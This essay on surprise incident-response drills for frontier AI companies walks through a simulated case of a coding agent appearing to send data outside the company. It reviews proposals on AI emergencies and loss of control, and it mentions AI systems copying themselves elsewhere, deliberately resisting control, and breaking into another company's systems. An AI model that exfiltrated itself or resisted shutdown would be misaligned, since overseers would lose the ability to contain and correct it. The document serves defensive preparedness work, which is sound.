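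Speed alone is a poor goal, because a company could respond quickly by shutting down its models at every alert. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a method from aviation and other dangerous industries that examines how each order in a system could lead to harm. Someone might fail to give the order, give it when it does damage, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. For a shutdown order, this suggests drills with a real danger, a false alarm, a danger that grows while staff hesitate, and a shutdown that staff must decide when to end. The company would then count unnecessary shutdowns as well as slow ones.

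### A drill from start to finish

Suppose a company has a model that customers use through a website and its engineers use as a coding agent. The company's response plan gives the head of safety the power to withdraw a model and names a deputy. The company also has an on-call rota for nights and weekends.

The company invites an outside team to hold a drill at any time in the next three months. Only two employees know about it. The head of security has checked that the drill can do no damage and will stop it if a real incident begins, and the head of safety has agreed not to answer the phone during the drill.

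At 02:10 on a Saturday, the testers copy a large file of random numbers to their own server from a machine that an internal coding agent uses. In the company's records, it looks as if the agent has sent something valuable outside. The testers don't try to hide the transfer. According to the company's documents, its monitoring will catch this kind of event, and the drill is meant to show what people do next.

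The monitoring software raises an alert at 02:14, but it goes into a queue and doesn't ring anyone's phone. The engineer on call sees it at 03:25. She keeps trying to reach the head of safety, because the plan doesn't say how long to wait before trying someone else, and reaches the deputy at 04:40. He is sure he has the authority to withdraw the customers' version, but not to stop the internal agents, which hundreds of colleagues depend on. After calling two other executives, he orders both at 05:30.

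At this point an observer tells everyone this is a drill and asks them to carry on. By 06:15, engineers have moved 1% of customers to an older model. The internal agents run until 09:50, because nobody on the weekend shift has permission to stop them. Meanwhile, an engineer restarts one of the agents and erases records that investigators would have needed. A safe version of the agents is running by 13:50. At 16:30 the company sends its warning to an observer standing in for the state authorities.

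The observers list six faults:

- Night alerts rang nobody's phone.
- The plan set no time limit for waiting for an absent decision-maker.
- The deputy was unsure of his powers.
- Nobody on the weekend shift could stop the internal agents.
- Staff did not preserve the records.
- Nobody warned outsiders until long after the agents had stopped.

The company marks all six as corrected within two months. The testers return three weeks later, at 23:40 on a Sunday, with a different warning sign. A different engineer is on call, and the head of safety is again unreachable.

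| Step | First drill | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 h 15 min | 12 min |
| Reach someone with authority | 1 h 15 min | 18 min |
| Decide | 50 min | 45 min |
| Contain | 4 h 20 min | 1 h 5 min |
| Total from warning sign to containment | 7 h 40 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Notify outsiders, counted from noticing | 13 h 5 min | 5 h 30 min |
| Restore service, counted from containment | 4 h | 2 h 10 min |

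Containment now takes less than a third as long as before, but the decision is hardly any faster. The company had rewritten the plan to make the deputy's powers clear, but nobody had told the deputy. The new plan also includes an early warning to outsiders, but the engineer on call had not read that page. The company has therefore corrected only four of the six faults, although its own list marks all six as corrected.

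The lost records would have mattered a great deal in a real incident. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal published to invite criticism, makes preserving evidence the priority for the first six hours. Before settling on an explanation, staff would save logs and record which versions of the model were running. Anthropic later had to revise its first account of its break-ins, which shows why this is sensible. Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the model quickly, and a drill can reveal problems such as a shutdown that deletes the logs.

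#### Disruption and cost

Customers would barely notice this drill, but moving 1% of them to another model is easier than moving all of them. A trial that small would miss the kind of delay that OpenAI had when it rolled back GPT-4o. To test for such delays, the company could also move all of its customers once a year, at a quiet hour and with notice.

Stopping the internal agents is more disruptive, because engineers lose a morning's work. That disruption is a reason to include it in the drill. If the company can't tolerate a few hours without its agents, a deputy will hesitate to stop them in a real emergency.

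Too many drills could also teach staff to treat a real alert as another test. The invented company runs few enough drills that most alarming events are not drills, and staff must treat each event as real until an observer tells them otherwise.

Drills take a modest amount of staff time. If 20 employees each spend four hours on a drill and three testers each spend two weeks preparing it and analyzing the results, the drill takes 320 working hours. Twelve a year would take 3,840 hours, or about two full-time jobs.

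Outside scrutiny can be expensive and take much longer than planned. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned two days on site but stayed for six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. They had to study roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, whereas a drill with one planted file would leave far less to read.

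The incident itself was also expensive. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Given these figures, a large developer would find it hard to argue that it can't afford two extra salaries. But the figures don't prove that drills pay for themselves, because nobody knows how many incidents drills would prevent or shorten.

### How many drills are enough

The invented company's retest went well, but one good result says little about the next emergency. Even ten would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose each drill has the same probability *p* of failing, for example by missing a time limit for containment, and that the result of one drill does not affect another. The probability that *n* drills in a row all succeed is then:

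*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with ten clean drills at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

*(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26*

A company that fails 26% of drills has a 5% chance of passing ten in a row. Ten straight passes are therefore strong evidence against a failure rate above 26%, but a rate of 20% or 10% is still quite possible.

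The same equation gives the number of clean drills that a company needs to show that its failure rate is below a chosen level:

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

For a failure rate of 5%, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, so the company needs 59 drills without a failure. If it fails one, it needs 93 drills in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean drills needed | Time needed at one drill a month |
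|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 10 months |
| 10% | 29 | Nearly 2½ years |
| 5% | 59 | Nearly 5 years |
| 1% | 299 | Nearly 25 years |

These numbers are optimistic, because real drills won't fully meet the assumptions. Ten drills with the same engineer on call are not independent, since they mostly test that engineer. An office that is open nine hours a day, five days a week, is closed for 73% of the week, so drills held on weekday afternoons don't test the response at most of the times when an emergency could begin. If the company chose the hour of each drill at random, about seven in ten would fall at night or on a weekend.

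The failure rate also changes. Each correction should lower it, so clean drills from before and after a correction don't measure quite the same thing. New models and new staff could raise it again. After five years of monthly drills, the combined results would mostly show how the company used to perform, rather than how it would perform now.

The most doubtful assumption is that drills resemble real events. A real thief might try to spread to other machines, for example, which a planted file doesn't do. If drills are easier than real emergencies, the failure rate in an emergency could be well above 5% even after 59 drills without a failure.

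Testing the parts of a response separately takes less effort than testing them together. The company could ring the person on call at a random hour every week, and check every day that a test alert reaches a phone. But each part has to be more reliable than the whole response needs to be. If noticing the problem, reaching someone, deciding what to do and containing the problem each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, all four work only 81% of the time. Separate tests would also miss faults that appear when one person hands over to another. For example, a deputy might answer the phone at once but not know what he is allowed to order.

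Recording how long each drill took is more informative than recording only whether the company passed. If the limit is 12 hours, ten drills that took one to three hours show a comfortable margin, while ten that took ten to twelve hours give the company good reason to worry, even though it passed them all. Neither set of times rules out a rare breakdown in which nobody answers.

Drills are better at finding common faults than at proving that rare ones are absent. A fault that spoils 25% of responses has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in ten drills, while one that spoils 5% has only a 40% chance. A company with a small budget should therefore begin with a few full drills and expect them to fail. Aiming for a certain pass rate is reasonable only once failures have become hard to find.

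### Proposals for AI emergencies

Researchers have recommended exercises for AI emergencies since at least 2024, when Wasil, Smith and colleagues urged the US government to hold regular drills, run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and station inspectors inside AI companies (*AI Emergency Preparedness*). CISA and RAND have held tabletop exercises with officials, but these can't show whether anyone would answer a hotline at night.

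Somani and colleagues recommend that companies have well-defined procedures for escalation, meaning how a problem reaches someone senior enough to act, and hold regular training exercises to make sure the procedures work. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The time to notice is therefore especially important, because a fast shutdown is of little use once the model has copied itself elsewhere.

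Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) helps a company decide which events to practise. The organisation, which tests AI models for deception, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and sorted them by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Drills can prepare a company for deviations and the early stages of a bounded event, but not for strict loss of control, because nobody would be left to respond.

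Apollo Research also calls for "easy-to-enact" emergency plans. A company could easily test its plan by giving it to an engineer who has never read it and watching which steps cause trouble.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what to do after control is lost. If the cause is accidental, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs prepared in advance, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If an AI system is deliberately resisting, responders would take a planned series of increasingly severe measures, starting with closer monitoring and targeted isolation and, in the worst case, shutting down power and other critical infrastructure.

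Circuit breakers are the easiest part of the scheme to test because a company can trip one on purpose and measure how long it takes, which nobody can do with a national power cut. Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a threat and removing it would also improve how a company measures recovery. If a company restarts its agents before it has found the cause, the problem may come back, so its measure of recovery time should not count service as restored until the cause is gone.

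Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detecting and verifying an incident, and argues that a response should still work when both are done poorly. This is a sound aim for emergencies that unfold faster than people can react. But tests that started with containment would skip noticing the incident, the stage where AI companies lost the most time in the incidents of 2026.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to the invented drill. It proposes tabletop and operational exercises on events such as the theft of a model or the corruption of its training. It recommends that companies use these exercises to test their response procedures before adopting the procedures widely. It also recommends defining clearly who can take disruptive action, which would have saved the deputy in the invented drill most of an hour.

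More than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields helped rank the priorities in this agenda. Work on incident response came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance, apparently because the experts saw it as a cheap improvement but less vital than measures such as deterring theft by foreign states. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

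Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes furthest in saying what to record. Teams would play out an insider's attempt to steal from an AI company or an attack through one of its suppliers, and measure four things:

- how long it takes to assess a report and send it to the right people
- how widely the recommended protections come into use
- how long an intruder stays in the system
- how good the disclosure is

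Mehta would also compare responses under the proposed system with responses under current arrangements. This comparison would be more valuable than any single measured time because it could show whether the new procedures help. The paper contains no experiments, and the exercises are still plans.

Zhang and colleagues divide the work into the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. They recommend regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses, and blameless reviews, in which investigators look for causes without punishing anyone. But their main interest is prevention, which they compare to "fire-resistant building codes", while they compare response to fire escapes. Chinese standards officials have issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI, with ten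 categories of incident and four levels of severity. The categories help staff agree on what has happened but don't measure how long it takes them to agree.

None of these papers reports a trial of its own proposal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have slipped out of control, recommends that organisations which already hold security exercises add scenarios with autonomous AI agents. It also argues that one joint pilot with a company that uses AI would teach more about how teams doing this work should operate than further theory would. That seems right, since there are many frameworks but few reported response times.

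#### Rehearsing only what people can imagine

Drills test only scenarios that somebody has thought of, and the next emergency may not be among them. MIRI, an institute that has long warned about advanced AI, makes a similar objection to lists of warning signs in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). It argues that even the smartest people would produce a list that was "incomplete in potentially fatal ways".

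This is a strong objection to treating a good drill record as proof of safety, but a weaker one to holding drills. Whatever the model has done, most emergencies require staff to wake someone, find a person with authority, stop a model and warn outsiders. Practice at those steps should carry over to different emergencies. Practice at noticing an emergency carries over least, as New York's hospitals found when they faced a bird flu case without a travel history.

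Companies can still search for scenarios more systematically. Mylius's method starts from the orders that people and software give, so it can suggest dangers that a group of experts might not think of. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made in hindsight. The method also depends on an accurate map of who controls what. A company could also draw half of its scenarios from its own near misses and ask outsiders to invent the rest.

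### Who should run the drills

A company's own staff know its systems and can test small parts of the response every week, but they are less suited to judging the whole response. American airport screeners got better results when the airports tested them than when an outside contractor did. An AI company could use both internal and outside testers and compare the results. If containment takes one hour in its own drills and five in the outside team's, it should believe the outside team and find out why its own drills are too easy.

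AI companies have recently begun to allow embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee would, usually in the company's offices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues found that METR's account doesn't mention a test of escalation and review, which covers whether an alert reaches the right person and how quickly that person acts. The later investigation at OpenAI examined what the company's models had done in a real incident. Both show that outsiders can get access and make useful findings, but neither produced a set of response times.

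The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and discuss other options, including unannounced visits at a time the evaluator chooses. Evaluators with permanent desks at the company would also find it easier to hold a surprise drill, because staff could guess that a drill was coming if a team of outsiders suddenly arrived.

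#### Leaks and trade secrets

Word of a drill can still get out through the employees who help arrange it. Testers can reduce this risk by telling only two people and choosing the date themselves from a window of several months. Afterwards, they can ask each participant separately when they first suspected a drill. If the engineer on call had guessed from the start, a failure still counts, but a pass should be grouped with the results of announced exercises.

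Companies also worry that evaluators will learn their trade secrets and take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use only the company's own devices, have access only to what the assessment requires, and wait some time before joining a competitor. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined. With strong enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

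Qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and running drills would leave them less time to test new models. This is a reason for the company to do the weekly checks itself and bring in outsiders only for full drills.

#### Learning to pass

Once drill results affect a company's reputation, managers will look for ways to improve the score. Some changes will improve readiness, as the drill intends, such as giving the weekend shift permission to stop the agents. But a company might also raise its score without becoming more ready, by scheduling its best engineer whenever a drill seems due or by counting the agents as contained as soon as someone sends the order to stop them.

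Mehta describes the same problem in banking. Banks used their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, and chose assumptions that let them hold less capital. Regulators responded by setting a floor. A bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta suggests that AI companies publish a standard figure beside their own, so that anyone can see the difference. For drills, this would mean a shared definition of when each timed period starts and ends, with outsiders doing the timing.

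As in hospital drills, the testers can mix a standard scenario with unfamiliar ones. They can also vary the hour and the absent person.

### What companies should publish

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the scope of the assessment, the findings, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing conclusions, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the findings. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

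A useful public account of the drills could be short. For example, a company might report, "Outside testers held four full drills this quarter, two of them at night. We contained the problem within three hours in three drills and took eight in the fourth. Retests showed that we had corrected nine of eleven earlier faults." This gives the results without details an attacker could use, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures on mock attacks do.

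The report should count every drill, including those that staff recognized as drills or the company stopped early. Otherwise a company could hold 30, publish the best ten and appear to have a clean record. The report should also separate full drills from tests of single steps, since a hundred successful test calls don't show that anyone can stop a model.

Lawyers will object, with some reason, that a written list of failures could help anyone who later sues the company. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that fears such an order may keep its drills easy or its notes vague. Lawmakers could protect honest drill records from some uses in court, but they would still have to let victims show that a company knew about a serious fault and ignored it.

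#### Whether the law should require drills

A legal duty to hold drills would apply equally to careful companies and their competitors, including companies whose executives have made no promises.

A legal duty to run drills could easily become a duty to produce paperwork about them. Stelling and colleagues noted that even Anthropic's 2025 promise of exercises came with little detail about the response itself. A law that required only "regular exercises" would let a company comply by holding a two-hour discussion once a year. To be of much use, the law would have to cover unannounced drills, drills at night and on weekends, internal models, and a retest of every serious fault.

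Heavy requirements can also protect large companies from competition, because small ones can't afford to comply. Mehta would scale the duties to how capable and widely used a developer's systems are. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists, for example, does not need outside testers at night.

If a regulator fines companies for failing drills, companies will push for drills that nobody fails, and the regulator will learn nothing from them. It would be better to fine a company for not holding a drill, hiding the result, or not fixing a serious fault before the testers return.
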